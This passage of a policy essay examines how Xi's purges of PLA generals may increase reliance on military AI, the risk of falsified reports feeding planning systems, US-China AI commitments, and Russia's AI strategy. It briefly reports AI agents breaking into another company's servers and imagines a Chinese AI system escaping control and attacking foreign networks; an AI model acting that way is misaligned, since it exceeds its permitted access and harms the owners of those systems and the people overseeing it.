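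The Soviet bomb programme continued without a pause after Stalin died, but China's strategic research suffered after Mao's death in September 1976. The party kept control, but once Deng Xiaoping had won the struggle for power, he turned the country towards economic growth, and Cheung notes that the government drastically cut funding for strategic research. Even a prominent high-technology programme that began in the 1980s had very little money. The level of foreign threat may explain the cuts better than the change of ruler. Relations with Washington were improving when the cuts came, and the leadership returned to crash programmes for advanced weapons after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A successor to Xi would inherit a hostile relationship with the United States and an AI industry that earns money, so a retreat like Deng's is unlikely. A new leader could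 much more easily change how tightly the state controls the companies, since Xi reversed that policy within two years.

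## China's armed forces: purges, the chairman's authority and military AI

Xi leaves the details of civilian AI policy to ministries and companies, but the armed forces' rules reserve final decisions for him. He chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Since 2023 he has removed most of the generals who sat on the commission with him, while the PLA has been buying AI tools for planning, intelligence and command. If the purges and the AI purchases are connected, the purges could weaken human control, because a ruler who distrusts his commanders may be tempted to use AI for part of their work.

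### Final decisions for the chairman

China's constitution has put the chairman of the Central Military Commission in charge of its work since 1982, which officials call the "chairman responsibility system". Under Hu Jintao, the vice-chairmen, who were generals, still had considerable autonomy. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* describes how Xi turned the principle into detailed rules, starting in November 2012. The rules are not public, but according to a Chinese journal article, the chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments, major spending and the development of important weapons. He also signs every document the commission issues. Vice-chairmen need his approval to hold a formal meeting, set its agenda or leave Beijing to inspect troops. A decision to put an important AI weapon into service would therefore presumably need Xi's approval.

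Xi also disbanded the army's four general departments in 2016, because their chiefs could delay orders and had not always done what the centre wanted. Orders now go from the commission to five regional theatre commands. Party doctrine expects the party leader to chair the commission. Jiang Zemin had stayed on as chairman for two years after Hu became party leader, which left the army with two leaders to listen to.

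The chairman needs accurate reports because he decides so much. A 2014 regulation tried to provide them by requiring lower units to ask for instructions and report back, sending inspectors to check on them, and having staff verify information for him. Outsiders can't tell whether this works as intended, and Snape notes that too many requests for instructions can cause backlogs.

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman and a long-standing associate of Xi, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. In an editorial reproduced in Erickson (2026), *Breaking News Bombshell! Official Confirmation*, the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, accused both men of corruption and of having "seriously trampled on" the chairman responsibility system, but gave no example of an order they had disobeyed. The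 wording was harsher than in earlier cases against commission members, according to ISDP's *When Loyalty Becomes Liability*.

The quarrel may have been about military planning. The Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations* argues from later *PLA Daily* articles that Zhang differed with Xi over how to develop the armed forces. The American defence department says Xi has told the PLA to be able to defeat Taiwan decisively by 2027, a target for readiness, not a date for war. Thomas Christensen, a China specialist at Columbia University, thinks Xi may have seen slow progress towards that goal as disloyalty. Snape points out that under the chairman system even questioning a reform can count as disobedience. If so, a general who told Xi that an AI command system was not ready could be taking a serious personal risk.

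### From seven members to two

The commission that Xi formed in 2022 consisted of himself and six generals. He has since removed the defence minister Li Shangfu, the head of political work Miao Hua, Liu, and both original vice-chairmen, He Weidong and Zhang Youxia. The only general left is Zhang Shengmin, who spent his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. In August 2026 the legislature removed Zhang Youxia and Liu from the state's parallel version of the commission, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). When Zhang Shengmin joined the Politburo in October, he and Xi were still the commission's only members, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

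The purge goes much deeper than the commission. *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts 101 senior officers who have been dismissed or have gone missing since 2022. Only 36 of these cases are official. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares the full list with about 176 top posts and finds that the purge has affected roughly 52 per cent of them. Some of the missing officers may turn out to be ill or retired, so the true figure could be lower. Sixteen of the 33 people the party expelled in October were from the military, according to 黃 (2026), *中共五中全會爆9大異常* ("Nine anomalies at the party's fifth plenum").

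Xi can't replace these officers quickly. Officers usually serve three to five years in one grade before moving up, and Fravel estimates that the purge has cut the pool of candidates for theatre command posts by more than a third. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that by August 2026 new full generals were running some key commands, but many other senior posts appeared to have only acting or unconfirmed holders.

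### How the purges could lead to reliance on AI

Jaehwan Lim, who studies Chinese elite politics at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) that Xi distrusts his commanders and removes them, which makes AI look like a way to make up for the experience the army has lost. But many AI systems depend on information from the remaining officers, who have watched their superiors disappear and have good reason to report only success. Systems that learn from these false reports would give Xi wrong results that look precise.

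The removals are documented, but their purpose has to be inferred. Lim reads them as a sign of distrust, which would make them a form of coup-proofing. One of his arguments is that Xi could have refilled the commission at a single meeting of the Central Committee. The Central Committee met two months after Lim published this and added nobody to the commission. That fits his view that Xi is willing to tolerate the vacancies, though Xi may be waiting for the 2027 party congress, when the leadership will change anyway.

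Some evidence suggests that the loss of commanders has affected operations. Bonny Lin of CSIS compares how fast the PLA began large exercises after Taiwan did something Beijing disliked. It took three or four days in 2024 but 19 days in April 2025, when the theatre opposite Taiwan had no commander, and the 2025 drill was smaller and poorly organised. Xi appointed a new commander that December, and seven days later the theatre held a larger and better planned exercise. Lin accepts that the delays may have had political causes. Suyash Desai of the Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that the number of exercises on the Indian border hardly changed, despite purges of senior officers there. Routine training can evidently continue without senior officers, but complicated new operations probably suffer more.

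The PLA's interest in AI for command is also well documented. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for tools to predict political unrest from news and social media, or to help operational commanders plan a response to major events. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles. Another was for a command system for unmanned vehicles that would use DeepSeek's models, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Most of the contracts were small and had to produce results within three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The requests don't show which tools worked or entered service.

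It is less certain that the PLA wants these tools because it distrusts its officers. Probasco and colleagues state this firmly in their summary, but their conclusions say only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" for that reason. They repeated the argument in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article that calls the officer corps "weak and inexperienced". The Chinese leadership itself uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions. So the leadership had doubts about its officers that a planning tool might ease, but no public document shows that Xi ordered AI to replace the generals he removed.

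### What the army writes about human command

*PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, consistently rejects the idea that AI could replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases such as "the commander decides". Articles saying that a human commander keeps the final decision or bears responsibility for it rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 and those linking AI to command roughly tripled, so these statements increased mostly in line with coverage of AI.

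Under the doctrine, AI sorts information and drafts and compares options, and a commander then chooses, on the grounds that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that a *PLA Daily* article from early January 2025 gave AI's lack of self-awareness and originality as a further reason, and recommended that humans plan and AI carry out the plan under their supervision.

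This is weaker than a rule that a person must approve every use of force, because the *PLA Daily* also accepts arrangements in which a commander gives a machine limited freedom to act and keeps the power to step in. If a swarm of drones chooses targets within seconds, the commander may have little chance to intervene. The articles state an official position but don't bind anyone, and the commission that publishes the newspaper now consists of Xi and one general.

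The doctrine also does not settle which human decides. Lim finds that the articles defend commanders on operational grounds more than 20 times as often as on grounds of party control, and suggests that officers may be protecting their profession from both algorithms and politicians. But a system that sent information from every theatre to Beijing could let Xi give detailed orders himself. A person would still decide, as the doctrine requires, but the officers closest to the fighting would have less say. This would fit the chairman responsibility system well, though there is no evidence that Xi has asked for it.

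### False reports as data

PLA officers falsified reports before Zhang's fall. The PLA's leaders have campaigned against "sham combat readiness" since 2024. He Weidong, who began the campaign in a speech, later became one of its targets. A *PLA Daily* headline from November 2025 described an army brigade that used to wait for its alerts on Thursdays. Disciplinary rules that the commission issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Lim found the Chinese term for data fabrication six times in *PLA Daily* in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026.

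These examples document the falsification, but the purge's effect on it is harder to establish. Christensen expects newly promoted officers to pass on only good news if they think their predecessors were removed for expressing doubts. But inspectors also punish false reports, so the purge could make some units more honest. Officers would probably fear inspectors more than they fear disappointing superiors when a claim is easy to check, such as the number of working vehicles, but not when it is hard to check, such as a unit's ability to land under fire.

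Suppose a brigade reports that 90 per cent of its vehicles work when the true figure is 60 per cent. A staff officer who knows the brigade might doubt the report, but a planning system trained on years of similar reports would treat it as normal, and a third of the vehicles in its plan would not work. Lim emphasises that this problem affects systems that use human reports much more than systems that use sensors. The table applies his distinction to some of the tools in the PLA's requests.

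| Tool | Main information it needs | Risk from officers' false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Planning operations and allocating resources | Readiness, supply and personnel records | High |
| Forecasting unrest and foreign crises | News, social media and business data | Low, although censorship distorts Chinese sources |
| Tracking ships and submarines | Sensor data | Low |
| Controlling groups of drones | Position and sensor data | Low in flight, higher when a unit reports how many drones work |

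Experienced generals would be hardest to replace in planning, where false reports would also do the most harm. But AI might help to catch false reports by comparing a brigade's account with its fuel use or with data from its vehicles, much as Beria checked his physicists' work against stolen American documents. This would help only if someone were willing to tell Xi the result.

The *PLA Daily* has published about 340 articles linking AI with data quality, covering problems such as training data that lead a model to fire at less important targets. None of them connects these problems with officers' fear of the purge. Lim acknowledges that either nobody has seen the connection or nobody is allowed to print it. The second seems more likely, since the commission's own rules already warn about fabricated results. Officers may well discuss the problem in secret, but Lim argues that an army can't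 easily debate or train against a problem its own press can't mention.

### Other explanations for the purges

Corruption may explain the purges better than fear of a coup. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow studied the careers of 43 officers whom the American defence department lists as purged between 2023 and 2025. Of the first 15 whose purge dates are known, 13 came from the Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear missiles, or from the system that buys equipment. Investigators said that Li Shangfu, who had run the equipment department, took huge bribes and "polluted" the equipment sector. After Xi gave a speech on corruption in June 2024, 21 of the next 25 came from other parts of the military, and most of the 25 were operational commanders.

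Wuthnow concludes that procurement corruption started the purge but does not explain all of it. He thinks Xi widened the campaign to get the army ready for war. He finds less support for a factional struggle, since most of the officers had no career link to the leading generals, and he thinks a wish to consolidate power best fits the fall of Zhang Youxia. Career records can't show what Xi feared, however. Whatever his motive, the purge leaves much the same vacancies and fear among officers, so Lim's argument about false reports could hold even if the purge was an honest attempt to clean up the army. Corruption would also add a danger, because an officer who took bribes for faulty missiles could take them for faulty AI, which is harder to inspect.

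Phillip Saunders, who directs research on China's military at the US National Defense University, doubts that Xi controlled the military as fully as the rules implied. *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (Saunders 2026) describes a tacit bargain in which the party left the generals considerable freedom in military affairs in return for political loyalty. Xi claimed the right to make every decision but still respected the military's customs. Each service received its share of promotions, officers advanced with their age group, and the military's own commissars and inspectors policed it. Snape gives the written rules more weight and thinks they had weakened the commission before the purge. Both accounts can be right, because Xi could control the decisions brought to him and still know little about how officers got their jobs.

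If Saunders is right, the officials who supervised the army's loyalty failed Xi as badly as its commanders did, since several of those officials have been purged too. AI might then appeal to Xi more for monitoring officers than for advising them or planning battles, because monitoring would guard more directly against a coup. Probasco and colleagues found requests for tools that would recover deleted files from phones, find signs of gambling in payment records and score personnel by the risky websites they used. The researchers could not always tell whether the tools were meant for use on soldiers or civilians.

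The dates also count against a simple version of Lim's argument. The PLA was already writing about AI in 2018 and buying it in 2023 and 2024, well before Zhang fell. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) treats AI as an established priority of Chinese military modernisation. The purges therefore can't have caused the programme, and the United States, Israel and Ukraine have all developed AI tools to support commanders without purging their generals. The purges might still increase the army's dependence on AI. Evidence of greater dependence would be larger contracts after January 2026 for tools to do the work of senior staff, or official writing that gave commanders a smaller role. So far the *PLA Daily* has continued to insist on human authority.

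Research on other armies gives Lim partial support. James Quinlivan's 1999 study covers Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers guarded against coups by relying on trusted relatives and rival security forces. Xi has done little of this, and Saunders notes that using outside agencies to monitor the PLA has not been an option in China. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge argues that the damage coup-proofing does to an army depends on how the regime handles promotion, training, command and information. Promotion for loyalty and concentrated command would both be warning signs in China, while Xi's demand for realistic training is the opposite of what a ruler afraid of his army usually wants. Talmadge also found that some Iraqi units fought much better late in the war with Iran, after defeats had shown Saddam the harm his controls did and he loosened them. The PLA has not fought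 a full-scale war since 1979, so Xi has had no comparable test of his army or of the AI systems that advise it.

The disruption may also be temporary. Wuthnow expects the next generation of generals to be better educated and more comfortable with technology, which could make them better at using AI and noticing its mistakes. But they will owe their posts to Xi, and Wuthnow worries that they will find it harder to argue with him if he becomes too confident about a war. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) declares that the party has removed serious dangers hidden within the military. If Xi believes this, he may trust the military's next reports, and any AI advice based on them, more than he should. Saunders expects a successor to have a weaker hold on the military and perhaps to return some autonomy to the generals, which could include more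 say over how far to trust AI.

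## The United States and China: AI commitments made between two leaders

Xi commands China's armed forces through a commission with only one other member, so his word on military AI could matter a great deal. Since November 2024 he has discussed AI with two American presidents and reached several understandings with them, none of which is a treaty. The public knows of these understandings mainly through each government's own statements, which often differ. Joe Biden was president at the first meeting in the table and Donald Trump at the other three.

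| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | The leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Much the same |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Talks will follow on "best practices" for keeping AI models away from non-state actors | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet next "by November", and a channel for incidents | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", to meet next "in November", and a channel for incidents |
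| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | AI must not act alone in major military actions | AI should always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

### From Lima to Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to have their officials discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement and no project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from the US government's Sandia laboratories, also calls the talks' results modest.

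The Lima promise on nuclear weapons came six months later, when Biden had about nine weeks left in office. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to match it. The promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that detect incoming missiles. If AI software wrongly reported an attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, the promise would not be broken, because a person would still make the decision. Neither country can check the other's compliance, because software can change overnight and inspectors have no access to it.

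Neither Xi nor Biden needed a legislature's approval to promise that humans would keep control of nuclear decisions. Both probably intended this anyway. The promise was easy to make mainly because they gave up little by making it, so it is weak evidence of how personal rule affects such commitments.

Official US-China talks on AI lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for the talks to resume. A month later, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation against catastrophic risks from AI. Neither was speaking for the government, but people in their positions are unlikely to have made these appeals if they thought the leadership was opposed.

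Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue, and spoke of governing AI for the benefit of the whole world. Semafor reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the narrower aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. He also called America "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI. In July, according to Asia Times, Chinese commentators suggested that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing that lead. Each side could therefore present the talks at home as a sign of its own strength.

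Chinese officials describe the relationship as run by the two leaders. Asked in July about plans to discuss AI, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that diplomacy between heads of state had an "irreplaceable" guiding role.

### One dialogue with two names

The September agreement, the most concrete of the four, created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for each side to warn the other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, whose statements are almost identical apart from the technology's name and the date of the next exchange. Negotiators had evidently agreed on a text, which makes these differences more interesting.

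The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, and China's list of results still used "AI". The White House now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the dialogue's American title doesn't show that the two countries agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability.

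The two sides also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Three days after the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry said it would keep talking to Washington while supporting a central role for the United Nations in governing AI. It also described the dialogue as part of building a stable relationship with the United States. A quarrel over Taiwan or trade could therefore interrupt talks about AI accidents, even if both sides still thought the talks useful.

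Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stan reports that American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In July, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. No government ordered the break-in and both companies were based in the United States, so an American official could reasonably decide that China had no need to know. If a Chinese company's agents did the same to a Chinese hospital, an official in Beijing might also decide not to tell the United States, and neither incident would be reported through the channel.

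Little has been made public about the dialogue since September. Chinese and American teams had discussed AI during trade talks just before the summit, which may be why both governments wrote of the "next" exchange. On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the foreign ministry's spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department without naming it. On 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed but the warning channel was still being set up. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentioned a November session, and the two governments have not said publicly whether one took place.

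### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent announced the military understanding on American television on 20 November, the day after the leaders met. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the interview: humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and neither side would launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

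The three versions differ in what they would allow. Many warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version would seem to forbid these guns unless someone approved each shot, while the other two would allow them. The third version is the weakest. If a general approved an attack and AI then chose every target and when to strike it, a human would still have been involved in the launch. The *PLA Daily* already accepts that a commander may give a machine limited freedom to act, so the Chinese army could probably honour the third version without changing anything. American forces probably could too.

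The Chinese account leaves out the military understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for joint work on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, as he had in July. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", which it lists after farm products and energy, but it does not mention weapons or military decisions either.

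Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into something more specific, as officials often do after a summit. Or Xi may have agreed in private but preferred not to publish a limit on his own army while he was purging its commanders. The Chinese account of the Lima meeting did include the sentence on nuclear weapons, so a general reluctance to mention military AI would not explain the omission. The difference suggests that diplomats had settled the wording before the Lima meeting but not before the one in Shenzhen. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the summit that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

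The two countries kept competing over AI that week. On 16 November the American commerce department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The United States had also just signed a pact on AI supply chains with nine other countries, which the Chinese foreign ministry criticised as the kind of closed circle it opposes. Bessent said the competition was unrelated to the military understanding. He may be right, since a rule about who launches an attack doesn't slow either country's research. A limit on how powerful models may become would be much harder to separate from the competition, and none of the four meetings produced one.

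Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce are likely to dominate. The American government has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI would probably come between the two countries alone. In Shenzhen the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. A sentence on military AI in that plan, published by both governments, would settle whether Xi accepts Bessent's account. The two armed forces also have yet to finish a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) said in September they wanted to conclude as soon as possible.

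### Do personal rulers find it easier to cooperate?

Research gives more support to the idea that a ruler whom nobody can overrule finds agreements easier to drop than to the idea that such a ruler finds them easier to reach, though both seem natural.

Earlier research had found that democracies are unusually cooperative, especially with one another. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) asked whether three features used to explain this finding also vary among autocracies. The first is accountability, meaning that a leader who breaks a promise may be punished at home. The second is limited flexibility, since other people must agree before policy can change sharply. The third is transparency, which lets foreigners see how the government makes decisions and whether it means what it says. Mattes and Rodríguez expected single-party regimes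 to resemble democracies more closely than personalist regimes do, because a party elite can punish its leader and resist sudden changes.

To test this, they used a database of about ten million events extracted by computer from news reports, and compared how much pairs of countries cooperated between 1990 and 2004. Single-party regimes cooperated more than personalist ones, so a ruler's freedom to sign any agreement does not lead to more frequent cooperation. Other governments may hesitate to make deals with a ruler who can cancel them at will, and may offer less when they do.

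The finding is a limited guide to AI. News reports cover friendly statements and visits as well as serious agreements, and they cover open countries more fully than closed ones. A high count shows that two governments often cooperated, but not that they would keep a difficult promise for ten years. The data also end in 2004, under Hu Jintao, when China had a fairly regular system of succession. By Mattes and Rodríguez's reasoning, China should have been a comparatively good partner then and a worse one under Xi, because fewer people can now punish him or slow him down. Yet Xi met Trump three times in seven months, and each meeting produced something on AI. The two kinds of evidence are consistent if personal authority helps leaders reach modest, quick understandings but hinders agreements that require trust.

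*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel, 2009) examines military alliances from 1919 to 1989. Autocracies were more likely to break their alliances when a new leader relied on different social groups than the previous one, while in democracies this made no clear difference. Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith found a similar pattern in trade, which changes of leader disrupt more when the leader depends on a small group of supporters.

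The alliance study is more reassuring about China than one might expect. The important factor in the study is a change in who supports the government, and an ordinary handover from one Communist Party leader to another might not count as one. A collapse of party rule certainly would. But alliances are usually written treaties that parliaments or cabinets have approved, and allies build shared plans and bases around them. The Shenzhen understanding has none of these features, so even a democracy might drop it more readily than the study suggests.

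The form of an agreement seems to matter on the American side. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), by the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, found that treaties, which need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, lasted longer than executive agreements, which a president can conclude without that vote. Presidents may choose the harder route for promises they already expect to keep, so Senate approval may partly reflect commitment rather than create it. Either way, a president's choice between the two gives a foreign government some evidence of how long an agreement will last.

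Even when states sign a treaty, they often don't ratify it, which is the step that makes it binding. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examines this gap across 128 arms control agreements. In its data, 33 states had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it. That treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the treaty banning nuclear weapons each had about a quarter or more of their signatories still unratified. Inspections, procedures for settling disputes and the number of parties did not significantly explain the gap. Agreements with more demanding checks had, if anything, slightly smaller gaps.

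Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore think domestic politics is the likely cause, though they base this on individual cases and earlier research, not on a test of their own. In the United States, the obstacle is often the Senate. In China, they point to strategic calculation and to bargaining among the foreign ministry, the armed forces and other agencies. Both countries signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, and neither had ratified it three decades later. The Senate rejected it in 1999. Xi and his predecessors faced no comparable vote, so a leader who is free to ratify a treaty may still choose not to.

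### How earlier promises to and from Xi fared

In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets. Like the AI understandings, this was a promise between two leaders with no treaty behind it. The security company FireEye reported the following June that Chinese groups were making far fewer intrusions into the networks it monitored than in 2013. But the decline had begun about a year before the announcement, perhaps because the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, or because Xi was reorganising his armed forces. By 2018 American officials were saying that China was breaking the promise. Xi was still in power, so a change of ruler in China cannot explain this. Relations had worsened and Trump had begun a trade war, so Xi had less reason to hold back.

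Communication channels have been even easier to interrupt. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several regular military talks. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Regular military contacts resumed only after Xi and Biden met that November. Leaders' personal authority allowed political decisions to close the channels and then reopen them within fifteen months, but the closure came during a crisis, when the channels were most needed.

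The hotline between Washington and Moscow did much better. The two governments signed a memorandum on it in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Within sixteen months John F. Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev had lost power. Their successors kept the line, and Kosygin used it to contact Lyndon Johnson in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The hotline had a written agreement, equipment at both ends, and staff who tested it every hour. It cost almost nothing and limited neither side's weapons. An AI incident channel could share all of these features, which is a reason to expect more from it than from the promise about military decisions.

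### An elected president who deals in person

Trump's diplomacy with Xi looks much like Xi's own. The two leaders meet and their officials publish lists of results, without sending a treaty to the Senate. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, so the American commitment to discuss AI's risks depends heavily on advisers such as Bessent and on Trump's wish for good relations with Xi. Trump's reputation for toughness on China may also protect him from accusations of weakness, much as Nixon's did.

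Obama used the same method in 2015, and Biden used it in Lima. Presidents avoid the Senate because 34 senators can block a treaty, and a warning channel doesn't need a treaty. Trump, unlike a personalist ruler such as Xi, faces courts that can overrule him, which affects what he can promise. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not allow him to impose tariffs, which took away one of his tools for bargaining with Beijing.

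Congress can weaken an understanding between the two leaders by passing tighter limits on chip exports, whatever the president has told Xi, or make it last by turning a president's promise into law. In December 2024, a month after the Lima meeting, Biden signed a defence act in which Congress declared it American policy that AI must not undermine the principle that people carry out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This declaration is weaker than a ban with penalties, but it stayed in force when Biden left office. Since 2023 the government has also had to report certain important non-binding agreements to Congress, but an understanding that exists only as remarks on television may not be covered, because there may be no document to report.

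A new American president can also easily reverse the last one's commitments. Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Obama had never sent to the Senate as a treaty. In 2019 he also left a ratified treaty, the ban on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan had signed with Gorbachev, after accusing Russia of violating it. Chinese officials have reason to wonder whether any American promise on AI will last beyond an election, just as Americans wonder who will follow Xi. But the Chinese know that Trump's term ends in January 2029, while nobody can say when Xi's rule will end.

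### If either leader left

Trump will almost certainly leave office first, since Xi is likely to stay until at least 2032. A new president would find no agreed text on military AI, only Bessent's three sentences and a Chinese account that omits them. The new administration could drop the understanding without announcing it, and could say it had never known what the understanding was. Keeping it would also be easy, because the Pentagon has had its own rules on human judgment over the use of force since 2012. A defence secretary can rewrite those rules without Congress, and American practice would depend much more on them than on what Trump told Xi.

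Neither government has publicly withdrawn the Lima promise, even though Trump replaced Biden and cancelled Biden's main order on AI. Official talks, however, stopped for about two years. A general principle that requires no action lasts almost by default, but a dialogue stops when the people arranging meetings leave or their superiors lose interest. If that pattern holds, the principle that humans should control major military action would outlast Trump's presidency, but the new dialogue might not.

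Officials can reduce that risk while both leaders are still in office. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the talks stay a modest exchange of technical practice, include senior officials and real experts on both sides, and leave out export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the work to take at least one to two years and calls for institutions in each country that can define dangerous capabilities and speak with authority. Experts who have met repeatedly are more likely to contact each other after an election. But purges in China could remove the Chinese experts, and the exchange would not limit either country's weapons.

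If Xi died or fell ill, his successor could safely repeat the party's published position that AI must stay under human control, but would inherit no published promise to the United States about military decisions. During a struggle for power, a candidate would gain little by confirming such a promise, and rivals could call it a concession to the country that restricts China's access to chips. Chinese commanders would probably go on as before, since the military's own newspaper already says that people make the final decisions.

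The incident channel would be at greater risk. If a Chinese AI system got out of control and began attacking foreign networks during a succession struggle, someone in Beijing would have to admit this to Washington within hours. Under Xi, an official who dared to bring him the news could ask for his permission. Without him, it might be unclear who could give permission, and whoever contacted Washington could later be charged with betraying state secrets. A written rule that named the responsible office and required it to report certain events would protect that official, whose safest choice would otherwise be to wait.

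## Russia: a personal war, military AI and resistance to weapons rules

Russia is not part of the understandings on AI between Xi and Trump. Vladimir Putin has led the country as president or prime minister since 1999, and a 2020 constitutional change allows him to stay president until 2036. He said early on that AI would decide who ruled the world, but Russia has since fallen far behind in advanced AI. It has moved much faster in putting AI into weapons since Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and its diplomats have helped block a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets.

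### A prediction without a crash programme

On 1 September 2017 Putin told a group of students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came first. According to *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024), Putin has also likened Russia's AI industry to the development of Soviet nuclear weapons after the 1940s. But he gave much of the work on AI to a bank, whereas Stalin's bomb project had first claim on the state's labour and materials.

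Sberbank is Russia's largest bank, and the state owns just over half of it. Its head, Herman Gref, worked in the St Petersburg city government in the 1990s, as Putin did, and later became Putin's economy minister. In 2019 Putin asked the government to draft a national AI strategy with Sberbank's help, and he signed the strategy that October. Sberbank also makes GigaChat, one of the two best-known Russian chatbots, along with the one from Yandex, the country's main search company.

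Russian media reported in 2020 that Katerina Tikhonova, whom Reuters had earlier identified as Putin's younger daughter, would run a new AI institute at Moscow State University. The Kremlin has never confirmed that she is his daughter.

In February 2024 Putin approved a revised AI strategy. It aimed to raise Russia's total supercomputing power from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030, and the number of AI graduates from about 3,000 a year to 15,500. El Capitan, a single American supercomputer, reached 1.7 exaflops later in 2024, more than the minimum Russia set for the whole country in 2030.

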